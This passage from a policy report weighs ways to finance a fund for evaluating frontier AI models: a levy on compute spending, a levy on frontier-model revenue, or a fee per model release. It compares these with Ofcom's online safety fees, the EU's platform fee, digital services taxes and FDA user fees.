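A reference price avoids this if the fund bases it on long contracts between unrelated companies. Prices for short rentals are usually higher, so using them would overcharge owners. The fund would have to publish a price for each type of chip every year. Setting one is harder for chips that developers design for themselves, because few independent companies rent them out. The fund could estimate their price from that of a commercial chip with similar performance on the same training job.

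The owner would report the number of chips, which brings back the weakness of self-reporting. Chip makers could supply a second count by reporting their deliveries. The November rule already has a version of this for some exports. WilmerHale reports that suppliers can ship to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand without a licence if the recipient has an American headquarters or parent and the supplier sends the bureau detailed monthly reports. A levy law could require similar reports on domestic deliveries. Electricity bills would help expose a data centre that ran more chips than its owner declared.

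### Sales within a group and computing paid for in shares

Some developers buy computing from a sister company, which can set almost any price. If a group's cloud arm charged its AI laboratory $0.50 for a chip-hour worth $2, the levy base would shrink by 75% and the group as a whole would lose nothing. The fund should ignore the internal invoice and calculate the levy from the reference price.

This requires a careful affiliate rule. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. The drafters probably meant to include direct control, but a levy law should use the words "directly or indirectly". The definition of development expenditures also leaves unclear whether payments between affiliates cancel out. If one affiliate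 bought chips and another paid it rent for them, a levy on the combined total could count the same computing twice.

A cloud provider can have close ties to a developer without controlling it. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. The levy could therefore adopt the 2024 proposal's ownership threshold and treat any provider with a stake of 25% or more as related to the developer.

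A smaller investor could still supply computing in exchange for shares. Suppose a developer receives computing worth $2 billion and pays $500 million in cash and the rest in shares. A levy on the cash invoice alone would be $600,000, instead of $2.4 million on the full $2 billion. The value of shares in a private company is open to dispute, so the fund should again apply the reference price to the chip-hours supplied. The levy would still be due in cash.

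Ordinary discounts for large orders between unrelated companies don't need this treatment, because they lower what the developer pays. If a price is far below the reference, the fund should ask what else the provider received. When a developer spends a cash investment on the investor's cloud, the levy still covers that spending because it appears on an invoice.

### Foreign clouds

The response to the export rules shows how quickly computing can move. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced chips appeared free to rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there met the demand. But the Chinese companies were seeking chips they couldn't lawfully buy, while a developer that moved abroad to avoid a 0.12% levy would save $1.2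 million for every $1 billion it spent, which would rarely cover the cost of moving.

Developers will still use foreign data centres for ordinary reasons, such as cheaper electricity, and a foreign provider may refuse to collect the levy. The developer should then declare the spending and pay the levy directly to the fund. Value added taxes often work this way for services bought from abroad. The fund could ask for the contracts and payment records. Foreign providers could also register to collect the levy if their customers preferred it.

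Collecting the levy through cloud providers can also reach some developers that other methods would miss. A foreign developer with no office in the United States may ignore a bill from an American fund, but it can't easily avoid a charge on its invoice from an American cloud company. The levy law would have to cover that company's foreign data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November rule also covers customers that train models for companies in restricted countries. The levy would need a similar provision for contractors that train models on a developer's behalf.

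### Splitting the work between accounts

A developer could divide its computing among several providers or open accounts in the names of smaller companies. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring", in which criminals break a large payment into small ones to avoid a bank's automatic reports. They recommend that providers report in a standard form so that regulators can combine the records.

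If the levy has no exemption, a developer saves nothing by openly dividing its workload among providers, because the levy is 0.12% of its total spending either way. If the law instead exempted the first $1 billion of spending and each provider applied the exemption separately, a developer that spent $4 billion equally across four providers would owe nothing. With a single exemption, it would owe $3.6 million.

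Providers should therefore charge from the first dollar, and the fund should refund the allowance once to each group of affiliated companies. The November rule's hardware limit similarly covers data centres that work together "as a unified whole", so an operator can't stay under it by dividing chips between buildings.

Accounts in other companies' names are harder to detect. The provider would have to report every account that spends more than a modest amount, such as $10 million a year, whether or not the customer is on the fund's list. The fund could then look for customers whose spending is far too large for their business. It could also check who pays their bills and ask developers to list every company that buys computing for them.

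## Consider a charge on revenue from frontier models

A levy on revenue charges developers based on what they earn instead of how much computing they use or how much they spend. Revenue is probably the most common base for levies among industry-funded regulators. New York, for example, bills utilities for the cost of its public service department in proportion to their in-state revenue. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, charges telephone companies, broadcasters and now online platforms in a similar way.

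Companies already calculate their revenue every year for investors and tax authorities, and outside auditors check the figures. Revenue is also harder to reduce on paper than profit, because a company can't lower it by spending more. If the developers that owe the levy had combined revenue of $100 billion, a rate of 0.12% would cover a budget of $120 million.

The drawback is that revenue depends on how well a model sells, which is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. Revenue from frontier models can also be hard to identify. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money from their models, so their total revenue is a fair measure of their frontier business. Google sells access to its Gemini models but also builds them into its search engine and office software. Tesla's cars come with a chatbot from xAI, a separate company. Meta has released models that anyone can download free and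 earns most of its money from advertising.

### Four ways to attribute revenue

Suppose a large group, G, earns $3 billion a year by selling access to its frontier model directly. It also includes the model as an assistant in its office software, which has 50 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, or $12 billion in total. The group's total revenue is $200 billion a year. A laboratory, L, sells only its models and earns $20 billion a year.

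**Direct sales only.** G's base is $3 billion. This is the easiest figure to audit, but it ignores the assistant.

**A share of the bundle.** Accountants usually divide the price of a bundle in proportion to what each part would cost separately. If the office software alone would cost $200 and the assistant alone $120, the assistant's share is 120/320, or 37.5%. That is $4.5 billion, which brings G's base to $7.5 billion.

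Under a token formula, the fund multiplies the number of tokens that the model processes inside the bundle by the average price that direct customers pay per token. If direct customers pay $3 billion for 1,000 trillion tokens, the price is $3 per million tokens. If the assistant processes 600 trillion tokens, its use is worth $1.8 billion, and G's base is $4.8 billion.

**Whole-group revenue.** G's base is $200 billion, and nobody has to attribute anything.

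The table divides the $120 million budget between G and L in proportion to their bases.

| Method (illustration) | G's base | G pays | L pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sales only | $3 billion | $15.7 million | $104.3 million |
| Share of the bundle | $7.5 billion | $32.7 million | $87.3 million |
| Token formula | $4.8 billion | $23.2 million | $96.8 million |
| Whole-group revenue | $200 billion | $109.1 million | $10.9 million |

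A levy on whole-group revenue is hard to avoid, but G would pay mostly for its success in other businesses. A supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would pay the levy on its grocery sales. The method also gives a large group a reason to move its AI work into a separate company in which its stake is too small for the affiliate rule to apply.

The share method works well if G sells both parts separately. If it doesn't, G has to estimate at least one price. G might prefer to count only the amount by which it raised the price when it added the assistant. If the software previously cost $200, the increase is $40 per subscriber, or $2 billion, and G's base falls to $5 billion. Under this method, a company that added an assistant without raising its price would count nothing.

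The token formula doesn't need a price for the assistant, and G can support the token count with its server logs. But the formula needs a separate price for each model, because a bundled assistant may use a small, cheap model for most requests. It should also price the tokens a model reads separately from those it writes, since developers usually charge more for written tokens.

The methods can give very different results for search advertising. Suppose a search engine earns $100 billion from advertising, and a model writes an answer for 30% of its 5 trillion searches. Attributing 30% of the revenue to the model gives $30 billion, although people would have made most of those searches without the model. If the answers average 300 tokens and cost $3 per million tokens, the token formula gives $1.35 billion. The law should therefore specify the method for each kind of product, using separate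 prices for products that customers can buy separately and the token formula for the rest.

### How Ofcom charges online platforms

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes Ofcom the regulator of social networks, search engines and pornography sites. In its *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act*, the British government argues that companies earning revenue from online services should bear the cost of regulating them. The fees must cover Ofcom's costs without exceeding them, so they are a cost-recovery levy.

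Ofcom's guide *Online safety fees* (2025, updated October 2026) says that every liable provider pays the same percentage of its "qualifying worldwide revenue". Ofcom had suggested a rate of 0.02% to 0.03%, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026). At 0.025%, a provider with qualifying revenue of £2 billion would owe £500,000.

Qualifying worldwide revenue is the revenue a provider earns anywhere in the world in connection with the relevant parts of its regulated services. The relevant parts are those where people may come across content from other users, search results or pornography (Wiggin, 2025). Revenue that other companies in the same group earn from those parts also counts, as Mondaq's *Paying The Price Of Online Safety* explains.

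When revenue comes partly from something else, the provider must divide it on a "just and reasonable basis". Ofcom suggests using measures such as pages viewed, time spent, advertising revenue and costs, according to Mondaq. The provider must explain why it chose its method over the others it considered.

Ofcom also has a test for revenue that a service earns indirectly. It counts some or all of the revenue that a company would not have earned without the relevant part, even if an unregulated service received that revenue. For G, the test would clearly cover the extra $40 per subscriber. It could also cover part of the remaining $200 if some customers bought the software to get the assistant, but G would have to estimate how many did.

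Under the Online Safety Act, a provider pays fees only if its qualifying worldwide revenue is at least £250 million, and it is exempt if its revenue from UK users in connection with the relevant parts of its service is under £10 million. Liz Kendall, then the responsible minister, accepted the £250 million threshold on Ofcom's recommendation (Kendall 2025, *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*). These rules leave very few payers. Of the more than 100,000 companies Ofcom regulates under the act, just over 40 sent it fee notifications for the first year.

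### The first year of Ofcom's fees

The regime came into force on 11 December 2025, and Taylor Wessing gives 11 April 2026 as the deadline for the first notifications. Providers had to report their 2024 revenue, with evidence and a senior manager's declaration that the report was accurate and complete. Ofcom planned to send invoices in September 2026 but sent them in October, halfway through the year they covered. Providers have 30 days to pay, although those with larger bills can pay in instalments.

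The delay arose partly because Ofcom can't calculate the rate until it has processed every provider's figures. It expects to be faster in the second year, setting the rate in March 2027 and sending invoices from April. Any surplus or deficit carries over to the next year's fees under *Duties of providers of regulated services*, the part of the act on fees.

Even with so few notifications, Ofcom had to use its legal powers to demand more information from some providers. Some had not supplied the recommended evidence or explained why they had departed from the guidance. Ofcom has since reminded all of them to:

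- list every regulated service, including those that earn nothing;
- say how they treated each type of revenue, and show the calculation behind any split;
- reconcile the total with their financial statements, or explain why they can't;
- convert foreign currency at an average rate for the year and not at one day's rate.

Ofcom found that it needed to ask fewer follow-up questions when providers sent a spreadsheet and a commentary. A fund for AI evaluation could make both compulsory from the start. It could also publish the names of the companies that notified and received invoices, as Ofcom does. Ofcom sends invoices to providers that declare themselves liable, so a published list lets competitors notice who is missing.

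The two-year gap between earning revenue and paying the charge on it would suit AI developers less well, because their sales can grow several times over in that period. If a laboratory's revenue rose from $2 billion to $20 billion during the gap, it would pay on $2 billion, while an established company with steady sales would pay on roughly its current revenue.

### Meta's case against worldwide revenue

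Meta has asked the High Court in London to limit the revenue base for Ofcom's online safety fees. In The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court*, a company spokesperson argues that fees and penalties should reflect the services being regulated in the countries that regulate them. The video game company Epic Games and the trade group CCIA support a base of UK revenue alone, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *Meta’s UK online safety fee challenge set for October; interventions accepted*.

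Meta's case against Ofcom began before Ofcom had sent any invoices. On 6 March 2026 a judge gave Meta permission to proceed (High Court, *Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom*, 2026), and the court heard the arguments in October. *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Meta's lawyer as warning that a few companies could end up "bearing the vast majority of Ofcom's costs". Ofcom replied that it had "struck a careful balance". The court had not ruled by 30 October, according to *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog* (The Indian Express), a report on a separate case.

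A developer's bill can depend heavily on whether the levy is charged on domestic or worldwide revenue. Suppose one AI developer earns $40 billion worldwide, a tenth of it in the country that charges the levy, and another earns $5 billion, four-fifths of it there. Each has $4 billion in domestic revenue, so a charge on that base would split a $120 million budget into $60 million each. A charge on worldwide revenue would take $106.7 million from the first and $13.3 million from the second.

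Basing the levy on worldwide revenue makes some sense for evaluation, because a fund has to test the whole model even if few of the model's customers live in the fund's country. The objection to it gets stronger as more countries adopt a levy. If ten countries each financed their own testing from worldwide revenue, developers would pay ten levies on the same sales, and the evaluators might repeat much of one another's work.

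An American state may have less choice than Britain. The US Supreme Court requires states to apportion taxes on interstate business fairly, and a developer would probably argue that the same principle applies to a levy on revenue earned outside New York. A state could avoid that argument by dividing its budget according to sales within the state.

Ofcom can also fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The Next Web estimates that Meta's fee would be a few tens of millions of pounds a year but puts the largest possible fine at about $16 billion, so Meta would have good reason to contest the definition of qualifying worldwide revenue even if the fee were trivial. An AI levy law should therefore define the base for its fee separately from the base for its penalties. If Meta wins, Ofcom may have to refund fees, and under cost recovery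 the other providers would probably have to make up the difference.

### The EU's fee on very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act divides the cost of supervision according to number of users instead of revenue. It lets the European Commission charge online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission charged them €58.2 million in 2024 to pay for its work in 2025 (Euronews, 2025).

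The European Commission first divides its expected costs by the number of services it supervises, taking account of how many days each service has been on the list. It then adjusts this basic amount in proportion to each service's average monthly users in the EU. For example, if costs were €60 million and 20 services had been on the list all year, the basic amount would be €3 million. A service with twice the average number of users would owe €6 million before any limit applied.

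The fee cannot exceed 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income in the previous year, according to the European Commission (2023). The Commission must also report on the fee every year to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and the central issue was how the Commission had counted users. The Commission had relied in particular on data from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, and had described its method in an annex to the decision setting TikTok's fee, according to the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025).

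The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled the fee decisions on 10 September 2025 (SCL, *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees*, 2025). The court held that the Commission should have set the counting method in a delegated act, a type of legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block, instead of in decisions addressed to individual companies.

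The court found no error in the duty to pay. It provisionally kept the annulled decisions in effect, so the Commission didn't have to return the money at once, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) press release. The decisions can stay in effect for at most 12 months after the judgments become final, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). If nobody appealed, that period would have ended in about November 2026.

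It is unclear what has replaced the old method. *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission gave lower priority to a general method for counting users. That decision may not affect the fee, because the Commission could adopt a counting method for the fee alone. *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) notes that the court didn't settle whether using data from outside companies is a fair way to count users. The same argument could therefore return under a properly adopted method.

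New York, whose law names no base for its levy, could face a similar challenge. If the state's Department of Financial Services first revealed its method in the bills, a developer could argue that the department should have made a formal rule. The legal grounds would differ from those in the EU, but the delay could be just as long. The department can reduce that risk by publishing the base, method and data source as a rule before it bills anyone.

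User numbers would be a poor basis for a levy on AI developers, because a company that buys access to a model may be one customer in the developer's records but serve millions of people the developer can't count.

### Developers that lose money

A platform that makes no profit pays no EU fee, because the fee is capped at a percentage of its net income. Meta has complained that platforms with many users can therefore pay nothing while others pay a disproportionate share. The same rule would exempt some leading AI laboratories. OpenAI, for example, spent more on research computing alone in 2024 than its reported revenue of roughly $3.7 billion.

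The next table applies the EU's rules to three invented developers and a budget of $120 million.

| Developer (illustration) | Users | Share of the budget | Net income | Limit at 0.05% | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 500 million | $60 million | $100 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| N | 300 million | $36 million | $20 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| O | 200 million | $24 million | Loss | $0 | $0 |

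The fund would collect half its budget. It couldn't charge M and N for the rest, since both already pay the most the rule allows. O might have the most capable model of the three. If it lost money because it spent heavily on training, the cost of a larger training run would help keep its contribution at zero.

A levy for evaluation should therefore have no limit based on profit. At a rate of 0.12%, a laboratory with sales of $20 billion and costs of $25 billion would owe $24 million, which adds about 0.1% to its costs. If legislators want to protect small developers from a sudden increase, they can cap the levy at a percentage of revenue instead.

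### How digital services taxes locate a sale

Several countries tax the revenue of large digital companies, and their laws show how to decide which country a sale belongs to. Britain's digital services tax, introduced in 2020, takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, after an allowance of £25 million a year. The user's location matters more than which subsidiary signs the contract, and companies can judge it from evidence such as delivery addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Revenue from a foreign advertiser can count as British if the advertisement is meant for people in Britain.

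France's tax, introduced in 2019 at 3%, applies to a company's worldwide revenue from a taxable service multiplied by the share of the service's users who are in France. If a service earned €10 billion and 5% of its users were in France, the taxable amount would be €500 million and the tax €15 million.

The French approach could work for a levy on domestic AI revenue, with tokens in place of users. A developer would multiply its worldwide revenue by the share of its tokens that it processed for requests from within the country. Business customers would complicate the count, because requests from a bank's staff in ten countries might all come from one server. The developer could ask its largest customers where their users are and use billing addresses for the rest.

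A levy shouldn't include the British tax's alternative calculation, which lets companies with low profit margins pay less as their margins fall and nothing if they make a loss.

### Sales through cloud resellers

Developers sell some access to their models through cloud companies, such as Amazon for Anthropic's models and Microsoft for OpenAI's. Under accounting standards, the company that controls the service before the customer receives it reports the whole price as revenue, which is called gross reporting. A company that only arranges the sale reports just its commission, which is called net reporting.

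Suppose customers pay a cloud company $10 billion for access to a laboratory's model, and the cloud company keeps 20%. If the laboratory controls the service, it reports revenue of $10 billion and a cost of $2 billion. If the cloud company controls it, the laboratory reports revenue of $8 billion. At a rate of 0.12%, the laboratory owes $12 million in the first case and $9.6 million in the second, for identical sales. Control depends on contract terms, such as who sets the price and who is responsible if the service fails, so a laboratory could rewrite a contract to lower its levy.

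Ofcom tells providers to report revenue gross or net as they do in their financial statements, and not to deduct costs that they normally report separately. This prevents a company from inventing a smaller figure for the regulator, but two companies with different contracts can still pay different amounts for the same sales.

An AI levy should use the price the final customer pays for the model, whoever sends the bill. The cloud company already has to calculate that amount to know what it owes the laboratory, so it could also report it to the fund. If the cloud company also develops frontier models, it should leave sales of the laboratory's model out of its own base. Otherwise, the laboratory's $8 billion and the cloud company's $10 billion would add $18 billion to the combined base for $10 billion in sales.

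The law also has to say who counts as the final customer. A software company that builds a coding tool on someone else's model should count, because it does more than resell access. If it earns $1 billion from the tool and pays the developer $600 million for the model, the charge should apply to the $600 million. If a company only resells access, the charge should apply to what its own customers pay.

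### Licences, free bundles and foreign sales

A developer could license its model to a sister company for $50 million and let that company sell access for $1 billion. If the levy applied only to the developer's own revenue, it would fall by 95%. As with computing sold within a group, the fund should ignore the internal price and charge only the group's sales to outsiders. Ofcom takes a similar approach when it counts revenue earned by other members of a provider's group.

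An independent partner is harder to deal with, because its sales don't appear in the group's accounts. The developer might grant the partner an exclusive licence and take payment in shares or computing power. The levy should cover the value of everything the developer receives, including payments that depend on the partner's future sales.

G could lower its levy even more easily by giving the assistant to every office subscriber instead of selling it for $120, or by charging $239 for the software and $1 for the assistant. Dividing the bundle's revenue in proportion to separate prices would stop the $1 price from lowering the levy, but only while the assistant had a genuine separate price. Once G withdrew that price, the fund could use the last published one for a year or two and then switch to the token formula. The fund therefore has good reason to collect token counts from the beginning,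 even from developers whose levy doesn't yet depend on them.

If the levy applies only to domestic revenue, a developer can sign its contracts through a foreign subsidiary and claim that the sales took place abroad. The digital services taxes largely prevent this with rules based on where users are located. If the levy applies to worldwide revenue, the location of sales matters only for exemptions such as Ofcom's £10 million rule.

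Collecting the levy from companies abroad is a separate problem. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* explains that if a company has no British assets, Ofcom may have to find its assets in another country and persuade a court there to recognise the British judgment. Some companies have deliberately structured themselves to avoid this, and Ofcom cannot seek a block on a site for an unpaid fine alone. An unpaid levy could be just as hard to recover. New York's ban on operating a frontier model while the levy is unpaid is a stronger tool.

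### Developers with nothing to sell

A developer can train a dangerous model before it earns any revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which a co-founder of OpenAI helped set up in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. At the computing prices used earlier, a fifth of that would pay for a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times New York's threshold for a frontier model. A levy on revenue would raise nothing from such a run. New York's law also exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its duties for large developers.

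The same problem arises with a company that gives its model away. If it has no other business, even whole-group revenue is zero, while other companies may earn large sums by running the model for their customers. A levy on developers would miss those companies too, because they didn't train the model.

The lost money is a fairly small problem. If a developer without revenue needed four major evaluations a year at $2 million each, the other developers would have to pay another $8 million. On combined revenue of $100 billion, that would raise the rate from 0.12% to 0.128%. They might reasonably object to paying for a competitor's tests, but they could afford it.

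The greater danger is that a developer that owes no levy might also escape evaluation, because a fund usually finds its payers first and then arranges their tests. If the duty to allow evaluation depended on training compute instead, it would still apply to that developer.

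## Consider a fee for each model release

A release fee charges a developer each time it releases a model. Unlike a levy on revenue, it would collect money from a developer that has no revenue yet, and the fund would count releases instead of auditing chips or sales. Developers that create more evaluation work would also pay more. In the illustrative budget, each major evaluation adds $2 million to the fund's costs, so a developer with four major releases would pay $8 million and one with a single major release would pay $2 million.

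But the fund has to pay its permanent staff even in years with few releases, and developers control what they release, when, and under what name. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with versions of both problems since 1992, when Congress first let it charge drug makers for reviewing their products.

### What drug makers pay

Before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), taxpayers alone paid for drug reviews, according to the *PDUFA Fact Sheet*. Companies now pay one fee when they apply to sell a new drug and a yearly "program" fee for each product on the market. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the latest rates, for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026.

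| Fee | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application that needs clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application that doesn't | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Yearly program fee, per product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

A product is one strength of a drug in one form, such as a 10-milligram tablet. A company pays at most five program fees a year for each approved application. If it sells a drug in one strength, it takes about 11 years to pay as much in program fees as it paid to apply. If it sells five strengths, it passes that total in the third year.

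Congress expected the 1992 act to raise $327 million over five years, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026) from BIO, a biotechnology trade group. The base revenue for 2027 alone is about $1.5 billion. That is almost 6% more than the year before, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The fee rates still fell, probably because the FDA expected more applications and products to share the cost.

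### Why most of the money moved to a yearly charge

Until 2018, fees on applications, factories and products each had to raise a third of the FDA's prescription drug fee revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). The 2017 renewal abolished the factory fee and replaced the product fee with the program fee. The agency must now set its rates so that applications raise 20% of the total and program fees raise 80%, according to FDA's *Assessing User Fees Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments of 2017* (2020).

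The main reason for the change was to make revenue more stable, since the number of applications varies more from year to year than the number of drugs on the market. BioPharm International's *Manufacturers Face Major Changes Under PDUFA VI* describes the change as a way to rely less on variable revenue.

The renewal also ended fees for supplements, which are requests to change a drug the FDA has already approved. Those fees had raised little money, and the FDA had found them difficult to administer. Dropping them was also meant to encourage manufacturers to keep their labels up to date. A fee on every small change to an AI model would have the same problems and would charge developers for fixing their models.

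At the same time, companies also lost the ability to request a refund if their fees exceeded what the FDA spent reviewing their applications. Without that refund, the fees are more like a levy on the industry than a price for each company's own review.

The yearly charge can also affect which products companies develop and keep on sale. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, the limit of five fees exists so that companies aren't discouraged from developing personalised treatments with many versions. It also reported a concern that companies would drop older drugs that make little profit. A yearly charge on every AI model still on sale could similarly push developers to retire old models. That would be welcome if a model had weak safeguards, but inconvenient for customers who had built products on it.

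### Waivers, refunds and second attempts

A small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee on its first application. Orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, are exempt from the application fee unless the application also covers a common condition. The FDA can also waive or reduce fees to protect public health, or when a fee would be a significant barrier to innovation. Small companies still find the fees a burden, and in July 2025 FDA commissioner Marty Makary suggested lowering them, according to RAPS.

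The fee is due when the company submits its application, so the FDA keeps the money even if it rejects the drug. If the FDA refuses to accept the application for review, or the company withdraws it before that point, the company gets 75% back but must pay the full fee to apply again. If the FDA accepts the application and later rejects the drug, the company can resubmit it without a second fee.

These rules would suit an evaluation fund. A developer could pay $2 million when it books a major evaluation and get $1.5 million back if it cancels before testing starts. A retest after a repair would be free, but only once, so that developers don't send unfinished models and use the evaluators as cheap testers. The fund could also waive the fee for a small developer's first model, provided that the model is still evaluated.

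### The deadlines that the money buys

Drug makers accepted the fees in exchange for faster decisions. The FDA first aimed to act on a rising share of standard applications within 12 months, and on priority applications and resubmissions within six. Later agreements shortened the goal for standard applications to ten months. The FDA commits to making a decision by the deadline, but it can reject the application.

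The fees paid for more reviewers, and reviews became faster. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the improvement might have happened without the fees. Companies later withdrew about 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the act for safety reasons, and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after, a difference too small to show much about the fees' effect on safety.

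Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh the two effects in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*. They estimated that earlier access to drugs under the first two rounds of fees saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn was about 56,000 years. They attributed much of the gain in speed to the fees, so their calculation has the same weakness as the before-and-after comparison.

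In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that once the FDA had review deadlines, its approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for approvals just before a deadline | 95% interval |
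|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinues a form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high. The intervals are very wide because companies withdraw few drugs. The odds could also be higher even if nobody hurried, because drugs with ambiguous safety records are more likely both to stay under review until the deadline and to cause trouble later.

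FDA staff disputed the conclusion in the same journal and said the data contained errors. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and said the pattern held. In 2012, Carpenter and three other co-authors reported the pattern again in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation. This evidence is a good reason not to sell developers a fixed date for a finding, though it doesn't prove that deadlines made drugs less safe.

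Developers will want a deadline for each evaluation, since an evaluation can hold up a release. But a developer could then present a missed deadline as a pass. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. This would partly solve the problem, because an evaluator that ran out of time would say so, and the developer could not claim a pass.

### The renewal due in 2027

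The FDA's power to collect these fees lasts five years at a time, and the current term ends in September 2027. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* notes that the agency will need new legislation to keep collecting them. The FDA published its proposed commitments for 2028 to 2032 on 14 August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). It scheduled a public meeting for 16 September and took comments until 16 October. The government has until 15 January 2027 to send the agreement to Congress.

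BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026) says the proposal keeps the existing review timelines and adds a one-time extension that the FDA could use at its discretion. The extension might ease some of the pressure that Carpenter and his co-authors described.

The renewal process is a warning for anyone designing an AI levy. Companies negotiate the goals with the FDA, which reviews their products, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has generally accepted the results unchanged. The fees covered 7% of the programme's costs in 1993 and 75% in 2023, so the agency now has much to lose if a renewal fails. As one protection, Congress allows the FDA to collect the fees only if public funding for reviews stays above an inflation-adjusted minimum.

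If developers paid for the entire evaluation fund, it would have no public funding to fall back on. Its legal power to charge them should therefore not expire every few years, and developers should have no part in setting its deadlines.

### What carries over to AI

The timing of the payment, the refunds and the waivers could all carry over with little change. The rest of the drug fee system fits AI less well, because a drug application is a single event. It begins when a company submits a file on a fixed product, and the FDA then decides whether the company can sell it. An AI developer, however, can change a model's parameters, instructions, tools and safeguards every week without changing its name.

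A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong reason to pay its fee on time. The FRONTIER bill would require a developer to publish a report on a new model by the time it is released, but the developer wouldn't need anyone's approval to release it. A release fee would therefore need something like New York's rule against operating a frontier model while an assessment is unpaid.

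The number of payers also differs. If the FDA's final 2027 revenue total equaled its base revenue, 20% would come from the equivalent of about 66 full application fees, and the other 80% would be spread over about 2,900 products. The illustrative AI budget has five developers and 20 major evaluations, so if one developer postponed two releases, the number of major evaluations would fall by a tenth.

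### How much a release fee should raise

In the $120 million illustration, $50 million of the budget varies with the number of evaluations and $70 million doesn't. The next table shows what happens under three fee schedules if the number of major evaluations halves or doubles and everything else stays the same.

| Illustration | Fee for a major / minor evaluation | Yearly charges | Income with 10 major | With 20 | With 40 |
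|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release fees only | $4.8 million / $600,000 | None | $72 million | $120 million | $216 million |
| Release fees equal to unit cost | $2 million / $250,000 | $70 million | $100 million | $120 million | $160 million |
| The FDA's 20/80 split | $960,000 / $120,000 | $96 million | $110.4 million | $120 million | $139.2 million |
| **What the fund spends** | | | **$100 million** | **$120 million** | **$160 million** |

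A fund financed only by release fees would be $28 million short in the quiet year and collect $56 million too much in the busy one. The FDA's split is steadier but leaves the fund $20.8 million short when the work doubles. If fees equal the unit cost, revenue matches spending in all three cases, and release fees raise about 42% of the money in an ordinary year.

That match depends on estimating the cost of a major evaluation correctly. If each one cost $4 million instead of $2 million, the fund would spend $160 million but collect only $120 million under any of the three schedules. The same five developers would also have to pay the yearly charges, which could be based on revenue or compute spending, so a lower release fee would change each developer's share more than the group's total.

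### What should count as a release

The FRONTIER bill comes closest to a legal definition. It applies its reporting duty to any frontier model that is "new" or includes a "substantial modification". The U.S. House text defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new way for customers to fine-tune the model, the release of its parameters, and a new feature.

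The bill's reporting requirement has a gap that would matter a lot for a fee. A developer could use more reinforcement learning to make a model much better at cyberattacks, then offer it through the same interface as before. Because the deployment would not have changed, the developer would owe a report only if the result counted as a new model, and the bill doesn't define "new".

The definition is also circular, since a change counts as substantial only if it calls for an assessment. The bill leaves the criteria to regulations, and each large developer would describe in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Developers might be fairly honest about this when the consequence is a report, but a $2 million fee would give them a reason to be less honest.

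Another part of the same bill has better wording. An emergency order against a dangerous model would normally also cover any model made by modifying its parameters, including by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A levy could start from that and treat every new set of parameters as a separate version. The developer would notify the fund of each version, and the fee would fall due at the earliest of these events:

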